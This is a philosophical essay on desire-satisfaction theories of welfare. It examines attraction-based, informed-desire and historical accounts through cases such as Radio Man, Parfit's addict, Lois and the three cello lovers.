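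But nobody forced him to go. He could have taken his walk and chose not to, so it also seems that he wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk. Both remarks sound true, yet they contradict each other if "want" means the same thing in each. Heathwood concludes that the word is ambiguous. Parfit gave a quicker argument. Someone planning a day out with a friend might say, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do", and mean that the friend should choose. This would be nonsense if "want" had only one meaning.

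In the behavioural sense, if you do something voluntarily, you wanted to do it more than your other options. In the attraction sense, you can voluntarily do things you have no desire to do, and refuse to do what you most desire. Heathwood doesn't claim to define attraction strictly, but he says that people who are attracted to something find it appealing, are at least somewhat enthusiastic about it, and tend to view it with pleasure. He also denies that attraction is just a behavioural desire with a warm feeling added, because he thinks the feeling is part of how the person relates to the thing.

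Other philosophers had already drawn much the same distinction. In 1986 Wayne Davis distinguished "volitive" desires, which rest on reasons and value judgements and come with any intention, from "appetitive" desires, whose objects the person finds appealing. Heathwood thinks "appetitive" is too narrow, since it suggests thirst and lust, and people are also attracted to job offers and election victories. L. W. Sumner wrote in 1996 that preferences have a plausible connection with welfare only in what he called the attitudinal sense, but he said so in passing, without an argument, and he doesn't accept a desire theory. Heathwood argues that a desire theory can solve several of its hardest problems if it counts only attraction.

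This affects both parts of the weighted sum. Desires without attraction get a weight of 0. For the rest, the strength s measures how much the object appeals to the person. In the behavioural sense, strength depends instead on choice, so a person's strongest desire is for the option they would pick first, and the next strongest is for the one they would pick if the first were unavailable. If a desire moves someone with a force of 9 but its object appeals to them with a strength of only 2, the desire adds 2 to the sum.

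The account gives plausible results in many of the cases that were problems for endorsement and coherence. The night watchman gains nothing from checking his locks, because checking them doesn't appeal to him, even though he is glad to have the compulsion. The surveyor gains from throwing cards into a hat, although he judges it worthless, and the man who is ashamed of loving another man gains from his Sundays. The man with dementia gains when his wife sings, even if he has few other attitudes left. But Forrester's desire machine is still as much of a problem. If it makes a woman delight in whatever happens, all her desires involve attraction, and she gets the highest possible score.

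### Pig Slice, the smoker and Lois

In Heathwood's Pig Slice case, you let a friend have the last slice of pizza and never regret it. In the behavioural sense, you got what you most wanted, but eating the slice appealed to you more. Suppose eating it appeals to you with a strength of 7 and your friend's having it with a strength of 2. Giving it away then yields 2 − 7 = −5, while eating it would have yielded 7 − 2 = 5, so you did make a sacrifice, as it seemed.

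Heathwood admits that real cases are more complicated. You might feel guilty about eating the slice, and this guilt would include a real aversion to having eaten it. Suppose this aversion has a strength of 6, and the thought of it has already lowered the slice's appeal to 3. Eating the slice would now yield 3 − 2 − 6 = −5, while giving it away would yield 2 − 3 = −1. Heathwood accepts that the generous choice is then also better for you. He thinks some desire theorists are wrong to exclude all desires that come from a person's ideals, because people who care warmly about an ideal can be better off when it is realised.

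This works well for people who make sacrifices reluctantly, but less well for people who make them gladly. Imagine a man who saves for years to buy a sailing boat, then gives the money to build a school for children he will never meet. He would have loved the boat, but the thought of the school thrills him even more. He never finds out whether the school was built. If it was, the attraction account implies that his gift did him more good than the boat would have, yet he seems to have made a sacrifice for the children. Barrett can explain this by saying that he wanted the school for their sake. Heathwood can also avoid the conclusion, because he has a separate solution for desires about remote events, but he can't reject it on the ground that the school failed to attract the man.

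The attraction account does better with the smoker who spends a miserable month giving up cigarettes. With a craving of strength 5 and a desire not to smoke of strength 6, the simple sum gave the month 30 units, and the endorsement rule gave it 180. Heathwood says that the man craves cigarettes with gusto, while not smoking does not really appeal to him. His desire not to smoke therefore counts for nothing, and the month gets 30 × (0 − 5) = −150. If he lives, the month may still have been worth enduring, because cancer would later have frustrated many of his desires. If he dies of the aneurysm, nothing later makes up for it.

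Heathwood was once tempted to exclude the smoker's desire not to smoke on a different ground, that he wants this only for the sake of his health. He now doubts that a desire has to be for something for its own sake to count. He imagines a father who badly wants to see top grades on his son's report card. The father may want them only as a means to something else, and might have to think for a while to say what, but it still seems good for him when the report card shows them. Heathwood thinks attraction explains both cases.

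His last test case comes from Fred Feldman. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she overhears other visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. She agrees, and so comes to want not to be eaten by a dinosaur. She knows she won't be eaten, and she feels nothing about it. Her day now contains one more satisfied desire than an otherwise identical day on which she never overhears the remark. In the behavioural sense, this desire is also extremely strong, because she would give up more to avoid being eaten than to get nearly anything else she wants that day. So a theory that counts behavioural desires implies that overhearing the remark did her enormous good.

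Heathwood denies this because Lois cannot muster any feeling against something so unlikely. He cites David Hume's remark that uncertainty increases the passions, and says that if she came to believe she was in danger, escaping would benefit her in itself. This second claim is harder to accept. Suppose a guard wrongly shouts that a crocodile is in the hall, and Lois is terrified for a minute. If the terror lowers her welfare by 20 units and her aversion to being eaten has a strength of 100, then on his account she gains 100 − 20 = 80 units from a false alarm. She may enjoy the relief, but that is a much smaller gain.

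Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, describes a distinction that would help here. He imagines three violinists who play at a party and never find out whether anyone listened. Newbie expects people to ignore her and would be thrilled to have their attention. Diva takes attention for granted and hates the thought of being ignored. Paycheck cares only about the fee. Pallies judges that an attentive audience is very good for Newbie but hardly matters to Diva, whereas being ignored is very bad for Diva but hardly matters to Newbie. He infers that the attitude that makes things good for us differs from the attitude that makes things bad for us. An aversion makes its object bad for you, but it doesn't make it good for you to avoid that object. So Lois gains nothing from the crocodile's absence, and the false alarm leaves her 20 units worse off. (The smoker's month is still a bad one, provided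 that he hates being without cigarettes as well as longing for them.)

The distinction also matters for compulsions driven by dread. Ayars points out in *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life* that someone attracted to fame and someone averse to anonymity both prefer fame to anonymity, and this preference may be enough to explain why each pursues fame. Similarly, a man who checks the stove ten times a night may act exactly like someone who loves checking stoves. But if he checks only because he dreads a fire, finding the stove off spares him something bad and gives him nothing good. An account that treats every strong aversion as an attraction to its opposite would wrongly imply that he gains something good each time he finds the stove off.

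### The addict who likes her drug

Heathwood treats Radio Man and Parfit's addict alike, assuming that the addict feels no enthusiasm for her injections. But he claims that an addict does benefit if she is attracted to the way the drug makes her feel and stays attracted to it while she feels it, even if she wishes she were not addicted.

Heathwood supports this by arguing that Parfit's case is unlike ordinary addiction. He quotes a standard description of addiction as compulsive and as interfering with things like work, relationships or health. Parfit's drug does none of this damage, so Heathwood thinks that calling the person who takes it an addict may bias our judgement. He thinks taking the drug is more like having a harmless new hobby.

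This seems right as far as it goes. People sometimes love things they would rather not love, such as trashy novels, and still benefit from them. Anyone who objects that creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves a person no better off would have to say the same about introducing a friend to birdwatching. The addict's regret also counts if it is a real aversion and not just a dispassionate opinion. It is now weighed against how much the injection appeals to her, not how powerfully it moves her. If the injection moves her with a force of 10 but appeals to her with a strength of only 1, and her regret has a strength of 2, her fifty years of addiction contribute 18,250 × 1 − 18,250 × 2 = −18,250, whereas the simple sum gave 146,000.

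But Heathwood has changed Parfit's case. Parfit stipulated that neither the injection nor its after-effects would be pleasant, and it is hard to see how someone could be enthusiastically drawn to the way she is feeling without finding it pleasant. So this claim leaves open what to think of an addict who longs for her injection every morning and then feels no different after it. Her case is not easy to dismiss, because there is good evidence that people can long for something and not enjoy it when they get it.

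### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. "Liking" is the pleasure the reward gives. "Wanting", which they also call incentive salience, is a pull towards the reward and cues that predict it. This pull makes the reward and its cues hard to ignore and gets the animal to work for the reward. Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks because the pull can occur without any conscious wish or plan. They argue that "wanting" depends heavily on dopamine, whereas "liking" depends more on other brain chemicals, including the brain's own opioids.

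In an experiment published in 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, to associate a cue with sugar. They then injected amphetamine, which increases the effect of dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a brain region, and tested the rats when the lever no longer produced sugar. When the cue appeared, the rats pressed the lever much more than they did without amphetamine. To measure liking, the researchers put sugar solution into the rats' mouths and recorded their facial reactions, since rats respond to sweet tastes with characteristic tongue movements. Amphetamine did not increase these reactions, which suggests that it made the rats work harder for sugar without making them enjoy it more.

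Robinson and Berridge think that addiction works in a similar way. Repeated use of a drug can make the wanting system oversensitive, so that the sight of a syringe or a familiar street corner sets off intense cravings even when the drug gives less pleasure than it once did.

The distinction between wanting and liking doesn't exactly match the one between behavioural desire and attraction. Gosling had a behavioural desire to visit his acquaintance, since he chose to go, but he felt no pull towards the visit. Liking is a reaction to a reward, whereas people can be attracted to things they never get. So if someone feels an intense pull towards something that gives her no pleasure, it isn't clear which kind of desire she has.

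Suppose that a woman has used cocaine for years and has had no pleasure from it for the last one. When she sees a certain kind of mirror, she can think of nothing else until she has taken some. If she still expects the old feeling every time, Heathwood has a good answer. In a note, he discusses someone who takes a drug because he wants to feel relaxed, but finds that it has no effect. What attracted him was the feeling, and he didn't get it, so the attraction account doesn't imply that he benefited. (Someone who has come to love the ritual of preparing and injecting heroin is different, and Heathwood accepts that the ritual itself does that person some good.)

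But suppose she knows that she will feel nothing, and the pull is as strong as ever. She longs for the drug, and in one sense nothing attracts her more, but she doesn't look forward to it with any enthusiasm or pleasure. Heathwood's descriptions of attraction usually apply together, but here only some of them do.

In another note, Heathwood suggests a more definite test. If you are attracted to something and believe that it is happening, you thereby take pleasure in it. The woman knows that she is taking cocaine and takes no pleasure in it, so by this test she isn't attracted to taking it, at least by the time she does. That seems right. If the pull alone were enough, Wyvell and Berridge's rats would have gained more from each piece of sugar after the injection than before it, although they seem to have enjoyed it no more. Railton suggests that desire combines positive feeling towards something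 with a focused striving to get it. On that view, a joyless craving is striving without the positive feeling that normally goes with it.

The same test makes the smoker's case less certain. If he would have enjoyed the cigarettes, he missed thirty days of something that attracted him. If years of smoking have left him with only the urge to smoke, going without was no loss in itself, although the craving was certainly unpleasant. In describing a man who wants cigarettes with gusto, Heathwood assumes that the smoker would have enjoyed them, and many smokers may not.

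### Explaining what appeal is

Heathwood concedes that "attracted" has a thin sense, in which Radio Man is attracted to turning on radios much as electrons are attracted to protons, so he speaks of *genuine* attraction. If that only meant the kind of attraction that bears on welfare, the account would assume what it is supposed to explain. He needs a way to identify genuine attraction without referring to what is good for the person.

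Pallies's theory suggests a way to explain appeal without mentioning welfare, which avoids the circle. According to Pallies, people take pleasure in something when they have a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares somehow caused a man to have pleasant feelings, he would not be taking pleasure in solar flares unless his experience represented them. Pallies holds that our attitudes make something good for us if and only if we are disposed to take pleasure in it. Similarly, we could say that something appeals to you if you are disposed to take pleasure in it or in the thought of it. The theory would still differ from hedonism, because if Newbie plays to an attentive audience, her life contains something good that it would otherwise lack, even if she would feel just as much pleasure if they weren't listening.

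But Heathwood can't easily accept this explanation, because he explains pleasure in terms of desire. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, he takes pleasure to be the subjective satisfaction of desire, which roughly means wanting something while believing that you have it. If he also explained the relevant kind of desire in terms of pleasure, his account would be circular. He recognises that either desire or pleasure has to come first. He thinks desire does, though he says that his account of which desires count would survive if pleasure did.

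If attraction comes first, Heathwood can still use examples, such as Gosling's longing for his walk, to explain what he means. This isn't circular, since we can recognise what Gosling feels about the walk without knowing whether it would benefit him. But the examples don't settle what to say about joyless cravings. The test that did settle it relied on whether the person takes pleasure in the thing, so anyone using the test must be able to recognise pleasure without first deciding whether that person is attracted. If pleasure comes first, it is easier to say what appeal is, but the desire theorist then has to explain why people benefit from getting what would please them, and not just from being pleased.

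### Seeing something good in what you want

Quinn diagnosed Radio Man differently. He thought that a desire rationalises an action only if the person sees something good in what they want, and Radio Man sees nothing good in a radio's being on. We can adapt this view to welfare by counting a desire as genuine if and only if its object seems good in some way to the person.

This view differs from Watson's, on which people's values lie in what they judge to be worthwhile, because something can seem good to you even if you judge that it isn't, just as two lines can look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. The surveyor judges that his game is worthless, but when the last card drops into the hat, it may strike him as a small triumph. By Barrett's reasoning, the view also avoids circularity, because it refers only to how things seem to the person.

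Bruckner defends a version of this idea in response to the objection that desire theories have to count quirky desires, such as the desire for a saucer of mud or a giant heap of lint. He claims that satisfying a desire contributes to someone's well-being if and only if she could, if asked, describe its object in a way that lets other people understand what she sees in it. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, he calls such a description a desirability characterisation. The person need never have given one, so the woman in the shed can benefit from the rain without having thought about it, as long as she could say something like "it makes me feel snug".

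The best-known quirky desire is to count the blades of grass in city parks. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who has no other pleasure and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Later critics of desire theories cited him as an obvious case of someone who gains nothing from getting what he wants. Bruckner points out that Rawls drew the opposite conclusion, that counting grass is this man's good. Bruckner agrees, provided the man could say, for instance, that counting soothes him as a walk on the beach soothes others, or that he loves noticing how blades that look alike differ.

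Bruckner applies the same condition to ordinary desires. He thinks that watching every sunset does a woman no good if she can only say that her family always did it and that it has become a habit. The characterisation must also be true, so she can't say that she enjoys how loud sunsets are. It must also be clear how the characterisation could be true, so someone who says that he operates a jackhammer to relax would have to explain how that relaxes him. But other people need not share the desirer's values, and Bruckner accepts that satisfying even a cruel desire can be good for the person who has it, though it is morally terrible.

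Bruckner also says that people should be able to stand behind their desires, which is a stronger demand than being able to describe them. The man who is ashamed of his love can easily say what he sees in the other man, but he can't stand behind wanting to see him. Bruckner imagines enjoying a dish of bull testicles immensely as long as he doesn't think about what they are. When he does, he is disgusted and loses the desire. He concludes that eating them was bad for him. It seems more natural to say that the meal was good for him until he thought about what he was eating.

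### Whether the description does any work

Lin (2016), in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, agrees with Bruckner's verdicts on the cases Bruckner's view is meant to cover but rejects his explanation. Lin thinks a desire is relevant to someone's welfare because something about its object attracts them. When the grass counter tells us that counting is soothing, we learn what attracts him. If counting grass is good for him, it is because it attracts him, and his ability to tell us why makes no difference.

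Bruckner had already considered a similar challenge, that whether other people can understand a desire seems irrelevant to whether satisfying it is good for the person. He answered that a desirability characterisation justifies the desire and doesn't merely explain it. If a woman tells us that a drug always makes her want a certain thing, we understand why she wants it, but she hasn't given any reason to think it is worth having. This distinction is real, but a justification may be good evidence that something benefits her without her ability to give it being the reason she benefits.

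Bruckner and Wolf (2018) reply to Lin in *Belief, Desire, and Giving and Asking for Reasons*. They defend a theory of what it is to have a desire, based on conceptual role semantics, which explains a concept by its role in thinking and reasoning. They say that Lin's and Bruckner's accounts count the same desires as relevant, and argue that this follows from what having a desire is. So they think Lin has restated Bruckner's account, not replaced it.

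But if everyone who has a desire can say what attracts them to its object, that ability can't separate the desires that count from those that don't. Bruckner used it for that purpose when he discussed the woman who watches sunsets out of habit. He and Wolf could answer that she doesn't really desire to watch them. They would then be giving an account of real wanting, as Heathwood does, and would need to show that people can't really want something unless they can say what attracts them to it.

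Some people can't say what appeals to them about a thing they like, which suggests that someone can be attracted to something without seeing anything good in it. Bruckner discusses a woman who likes to walk on the beach but can't say what she sees in it. If we can't ask her about the beach, but she describes her walks in parks and woods as relaxing, he allows us to guess that she finds the beach relaxing too. But if we do ask, and she can neither answer nor confirm any of our suggestions, he concludes that walking on the beach isn't good for her. This is hard to believe if she hurries down to the sea whenever she has a free hour and comes home beaming. Bruckner says that his account doesn't apply to someone who can never describe the appeal of anything, so it rules out a benefit only for people who can sometimes say what appeals to them.

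Bruckner is more generous to a heavy metal fan who can say only "I like it", because he takes the remark to mean that the music gives the man pleasure, which is enough. But if someone says he just likes collecting goat hooves, and means that he is drawn to it but can't mention pleasure, challenge or anything else, Bruckner holds that the hooves do him no good. This may be right if the man feels only a pull like the cocaine user's. If every new hoof delights him, that delight makes him much like the metal fan, whatever he can say about it.

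### Compulsions that come with good reasons

People often have more trouble explaining what they love than what they feel compelled to do. The mother who washes her hands for an hour says she is protecting her children from disease. Bruckner can reject this explanation because protecting them doesn't take an hour of washing. But some compulsions have true explanations. The night watchman can say that checking a door makes sure nobody has left it open, and anyone can see the point of that. This explains why the checks are useful, but a defender of Bruckner's account could reply that we need to know what the watchman sees in checking a lock for its own sake. The watchman might then say that a row of locked doors is satisfying. Many people would understand this, and it may be true in general, but he feels nothing when he checks them.

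The obvious answer is that the watchman has to be reporting what he himself sees in the checks, not repeating a reason that would make sense of them to someone else. Bruckner's condition does refer to what the person himself sees in the object. But then the compulsion is disqualified because the watchman sees nothing in checking the locks, however well he can talk about it, and this supports Lin's reply.

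Requiring that a person see something good in the object also handles Heathwood's other cases less well than requiring attraction. When you give your friend the last slice of pizza, you see something good in doing so and can say that it is kind. The smoker sees that not smoking protects his health, and Lois can explain what is bad about being eaten by a dinosaur. If seeing something good in the object is enough, you made no sacrifice by giving up the pizza, the smoker's month was slightly good for him, and Lois benefited from overhearing the visitors. Bruckner designed his condition for quirky desires, not for these cases, but a complete account of which desires count would have to handle them.

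One could require both attraction and a perceived good. This would exclude the pizza, the smoker's resolution and Lois's calm desire, because they involve no attraction. It would also exclude any attraction to something in which the person sees nothing good. The second requirement matters only if someone can be attracted to a thing that doesn't seem good to them in any way. A joyless craving may be an example, if we count it as attraction. But cravings also affect how things seem to people. While the craving lasts, cocaine may well seem the best thing in the world to the woman who sees the mirror, even though she knows she will feel nothing when she takes it. If seeming good in that way is enough, the second requirement doesn't exclude her desire.

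Bruckner's demand for truth could exclude her if she said that the drug would feel wonderful, because that is false. He uses this demand the same way against a man who drinks a potion of powdered rhino horn to cure his sexual dysfunction. Drinking it appeals to the man, and he can say why, but the potion doesn't work. His desire doesn't count because of a fact he doesn't know, and he would presumably lose the desire if he learned it.

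## Informed desires and desires with the right history

People often want something only because they are misinformed, as the man who drinks powdered rhino horn does. Many philosophers think welfare depends on what people would want if they knew more, not on what they want now. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes this view as the consensus among desire theorists, though he opposes it.

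*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two examples that make the view attractive. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. A man has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. The woman seems to gain nothing from getting what she wants, and the man would benefit from eating pineapple even though he doesn't want it.

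These examples call for different changes to the weighted sum. We could deal with the marriage by setting g to 0 for any desire the person would lose if she were informed. But changing the weight can't make the sum count the pineapple, because the man's desire for it has a strength of 0. To count it, we must replace the desire's actual strength with the strength it would have if he were informed. If that is 4, a slice of pineapple is worth 4 units to him today. Most informed-desire theories make this replacement, so they do more than select among the desires people already have.

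The simple theory can explain these examples better than it may seem. Heathwood defends his verdict on the polluted river by comparing the few minutes after the thirsty man drinks, before he falls ill, with the same few minutes spent thirsty. The man is clearly better off during those minutes if he drinks, so satisfying his ill-informed desire is bad only because of what follows. Henry Sidgwick complained that the things we long for often turn out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating", and thought that informed desires would solve the problem. Heathwood replies that in such cases the desire has gone by the time we get the thing, so the simple theory doesn't count that desire. The same may be true of the woman's marriage. And if the man in the pineapple example tries the fruit, he will want the taste while he is tasting it. The case for idealisation would be stronger if it could also explain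 what is wrong with compulsions.

### Cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive or result from a process he names cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment, while nobody praises, rewards or pressures her. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, whom Brandt advises to ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

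Repetition matters because Brandt thought people acquire many desires and aversions through conditioning. Suppose a terrier bit a boy, who grew up with an aversion to all dogs. Telling him once that most dogs are gentle won't change much, but he might lose the aversion if he kept picturing gentle dogs and noticing how they differ from the terrier. Brandt expected the process to remove desires that rest on false beliefs or unusual examples, or that a culture has instilled artificially. He also expected it to weaken desires that early deprivation had exaggerated, such as a rich man's desire to hoard tinned food because he went hungry as a child.

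But Parfit's addict already knows everything relevant about her drug. She could picture all 18,250 mornings in perfect detail and still wake up craving an injection, because the drug causes the craving and no false belief sustains it. Brandt accepted results like this. He held that a desire that won't go away isn't irrational, because facts and logic have already influenced it as much as they can. That is a defensible claim about rationality, but if we use the test to decide which desires count towards welfare, the addict's 182,500 units count again. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt has distinguished healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones, but the addict's case suggests that his test doesn't always separate healthy desires from unhealthy ones either.

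Vivid information can also destroy desires that seem good to satisfy. Suppose a man loves honey on his toast. Bees make honey by regurgitating nectar and passing it from mouth to mouth, and if he pictured this every morning for a month, he might never eat honey again. If so, Brandt's test implies that the honey he has enjoyed for years has done him no good in itself. Brandt counts a fact as relevant if thinking about it would change how attractive the thing is, so he can't dismiss this one as irrelevant. To exclude it, we would need to know which facts bear on whether honey is worth wanting, and the test was supposed to tell us what is worth wanting. Brandt saw a similar danger. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* quotes his remark that a broad version of the test would condemn a liking for carols or affection for one's mother.

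### The fully informed adviser

If people knew everything, they might also want things that would not benefit them as they are now. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. That self's desire to work on a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

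This is why Railton makes the informed self an adviser, who considers what to want for the actual self. Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. His fully informed self doesn't need a drink, but would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's theory clear fluids are good for him.

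The adviser handles some cases better than cognitive psychotherapy does. Parfit's addict would still crave the drug if she were fully informed, but as an adviser she would presumably want her actual self not to crave it. The adviser of the man who is ashamed of loving another man would know how the shame arose and might no longer feel it, in which case he could want the man to enjoy his Sundays. But he might still feel ashamed when fully informed, as the addict would still feel her craving, and then he may disapprove of the Sundays too. The theory also has trouble with the night watchman. His adviser would probably want him to keep his useful compulsion to check locks, and we would still need to explain why each check does him no good in itself.

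Shemmer asks how the adviser should decide what to want for someone else. He compares the adviser to a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. This wish serves the man's own goals, so we can't infer from it what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we might suspect him of wanting his actual self to suffer. Shemmer notes that requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular. The adviser could instead recommend what he wants for himself, except things the actual self wouldn't enjoy, such as expensive wine that only a trained palate can appreciate. Shemmer objects that this relies on the notions of pleasure and well-being that the theory was meant to explain.

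Shemmer suggests that the advice must make sense, at least in principle, to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. Under this constraint, an adviser who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require can't simply prescribe it to an actual self who would find it unreasonable. Shemmer thinks that Railton's theory is coherent and determinate only if interpreted along these lines, but that its results then clash with ordinary judgements about well-being.

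### Whether anyone could be fully informed

In a 1994 paper, Sobel doubted that anyone could know what all their possible lives would be like. People can't learn everything about a life from a description, so the adviser may have to live each one. But if she lives them in sequence, the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has had many first kisses can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone would. Similarly, an adviser who remembers a thousand concerts can't hear a cello the way a woman of fifty does when she hears one for the first time.

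Sobel also considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and regains all her memories at the end. Forgetting would keep earlier lives from affecting how she experiences later ones, but the judgements she made within different lives may conflict, and it is unclear which should prevail.

Rosati (1995) raises a related objection to theories that try to give people an unlimited "bird's-eye perspective" on their lives. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates the objection with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, you normally have to be a certain sort of person already. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser would be puzzling,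 but doesn't show that she is impossible.

Rosati also doubts that people would care what their advisers wanted. A tactless woman's adviser needs empathy to understand how much the woman's remarks hurt her friends. If the woman herself lacks empathy, her adviser's wishes may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's wishes mean to someone who hates chocolate. This is a problem for a theory meant to satisfy the resonance constraint. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals also motivate them. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to her adviser. That reply seems right, but it doesn't cover a woman who has no such ideal.

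Several replies try to make the adviser more modest. Norlin suggests requiring only that people know everything they are capable of knowing. In the post *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern argues that Sobel's objection assumes the adviser must never make a mistake, and that we can drop this assumption. But on Railton's theory, the adviser's informed wants make things good for the person. She is not estimating a value that exists independently of those wants, so it is hard to see what she could be mistaken about. A comment on the post suggests that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. This fits the theory better and lets it survive, but the theory may then have no answer when people choose between very different lives, which is when they would most like to have one.

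### Why information should matter

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why desire theorists should idealise desires. He compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch set the time just by showing it, it would always be correct, and a new battery would be no improvement. Similarly, people would have reason to correct their desires if desires were a guide to what is independently good. But desire theorists think that desires make things good, so they seem to have no reason to prefer informed ones. Enoch adds that it isn't enough for informed desires to give more plausible results, because philosophers could invent many theories that gave the same results.

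Sobel replies that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, not really for the thing the person gets. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would have. If wanting something makes it good for you, it matters whether you want that very thing, and Sobel thinks that accurate information makes a desire "more genuinely" for its object. He compares this to an ice cream tasting at which people cleanse their palates between flavours so that they taste each one accurately. The organisers need not decide in advance which flavour people ought to prefer.

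This is a good answer to Enoch because it gives a reason to prefer informed desires that doesn't depend on their results. But it doesn't help with compulsions. Radio Man knows what it is for a radio to be on, and the cocaine user knows that her drug will leave her feeling nothing, so each wants the thing as it really is. Sobel's answer also requires an accurate forecast of what each option would be like, and in an earlier paper he doubted that anyone could have one. He concedes that idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide such a forecast.

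Enoch also argues that Railton's worry about alienation concerns people as they actually are, which should lead desire theorists to count actual desires. Sobel answers that a man who would like butter pecan ice cream if he tried it isn't alienated from it just because he doesn't want any now. That seems true, but the man could find out by tasting a spoonful, whereas the labourer would need years of study and perhaps a different temperament to enjoy proving theorems. Loeb (1995) attributes the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions about value, one concerning motivation and the other knowledge, though he ultimately rejects the theories. The labourer's case suggests that these intuitions conflict, because the more his adviser knows, the less likely the adviser's wants are to engage him.

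*Desire's Own Reasons* gives another reason why information matters: it helps people want what would satisfy them. The paper argues that desires have their own standard of correctness, which is whether getting the thing would satisfy the person as well as the desire. Getting the ice cream you wanted, for example, satisfies your desire but may still leave you disappointed. On this view, something is wrong with a joyless craving even if the person knows all the facts, because fulfilling it would not satisfy them. Someone who accepted this could count only desires whose fulfilment would please the person, which would bring them close to the attraction account.

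### Where a desire came from

Many people's main objection to the addict's craving is that someone else caused it, and information about the drug doesn't cover that either. Historical accounts hold that a desire is genuine only if it arose in the right way.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has a false belief, so information would correct him. Elster was more interested in people who stop wanting what they can't have without being wrong about what it is like. He called this adaptive preference formation and attributed it to "a blind psychic causality operating 'behind the back' of the person" (quoted in Ahlin). He did not object to desires that are "deliberately chosen, acquired or modified", as when a Stoic trains himself to want less.

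Elster also proposed a test. A change in people's options may make them care more or less about something, but it shouldn't reverse their preferences. Suppose a woman who can't leave her village prefers life there to city life, but would prefer the city as soon as she could move. Her preference merely follows her options. It wouldn't reverse like this if she had lived in both places and settled on the village because she liked it better.

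In a 1991 paper on autonomy and personal history, John Christman held that a desire can be autonomous if the person wouldn't have resisted the way it developed, had she paid attention to that process, and if she can reflect on this without anything impairing her judgement. This test is less demanding than requiring people to choose their desires. In the later version that Ahlin describes, the person must not feel alienated from the desire when she reflects on it in light of how her identity has developed.

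Christman's test may help with the man who is ashamed of his love. If he thinks about how his parents and teachers made him ashamed and rejects what they did, we have a reason to ignore the shame when deciding whether his love counts. But if he is still grateful to them, the shame passes the test.

L. W. Sumner argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that people's lives go well for them if they are happy with their lives and this endorsement is informed and autonomous. Suppose a woman is happy with a partner who is secretly unfaithful. When she learns the truth, it is up to her whether to change her view of their years together. Autonomy depends on history, so her endorsement must also not result from manipulation or oppressive conditioning. Sumner would accept what people say about their own lives unless there is evidence of such influences. Ishtiyaque Haji (2009) proposes a similar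 restriction on desires, so that only autonomous ones count.

A desire's history doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with compulsions. If Parfit's addict had woken up one day with the same craving, without being injected with anything, it would be just as hard to see how satisfying it benefited her. Quinn doesn't say where Radio Man's disposition came from, and few readers feel the need to ask. A compulsion can also have an excellent history. Suppose the night watchman developed his compulsion on purpose, through years of practice, because he wanted to be good at his job. He doesn't object to any part of the process, yet checking a lock still doesn't benefit him in itself.

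### The same love of music

To find out whether history matters on its own, we can compare people who have the same desire but acquired it differently. Suppose three women love the cello equally and in the same way. Nora's parents sang to her in her cradle and took her to concerts before she could talk. Ines didn't care for music until a friend persuaded her to listen and explained what to listen for. Ruth was indifferent to music until a surgeon secretly put an implant in her brain, and she woke up loving it. Ruth has kept all her other interests. If all three hear a recital that appeals to them with a strength of 8, each gains 8 units on the attraction account.

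If only desires that people choose are genuine, then at most Ines benefits, and even she chose only to listen, not to love what she heard. Most people's deepest attachments would fail this test too. Nobody chooses to love their sister or the food they grew up with. (A rule that excluded every desire somebody else had caused would also exclude nearly all the desires of a mind that somebody had designed.)

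One could say instead that the surgeon bypassed Ruth's ability to reason, whereas Ines's friend appealed to her reasoning. Ahlin cites Gerald Dworkin's list of influences thought to undermine authenticity, which includes hypnotic suggestion and subliminal influence, and an implant would fit on that list. But Nora's parents also bypassed her reasoning, since she was too young to reason about lullabies.

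Under Christman's test, each woman judges her own past. Nora and Ines have nothing to object to, but Ruth would certainly have resisted the surgeon if she had known what he was doing. If the test considers only whether she would have resisted, her 8 units become 0. Yet she may think both that he did something monstrous to her and that she would hate to lose her love of music. Those thoughts are consistent, and both seem true. Many adults feel the same way about a cruel piano teacher. If Ruth had paid for the implant herself to share her husband's love of music, it would be hard to deny that she benefits, although the device and its effects would be the same.

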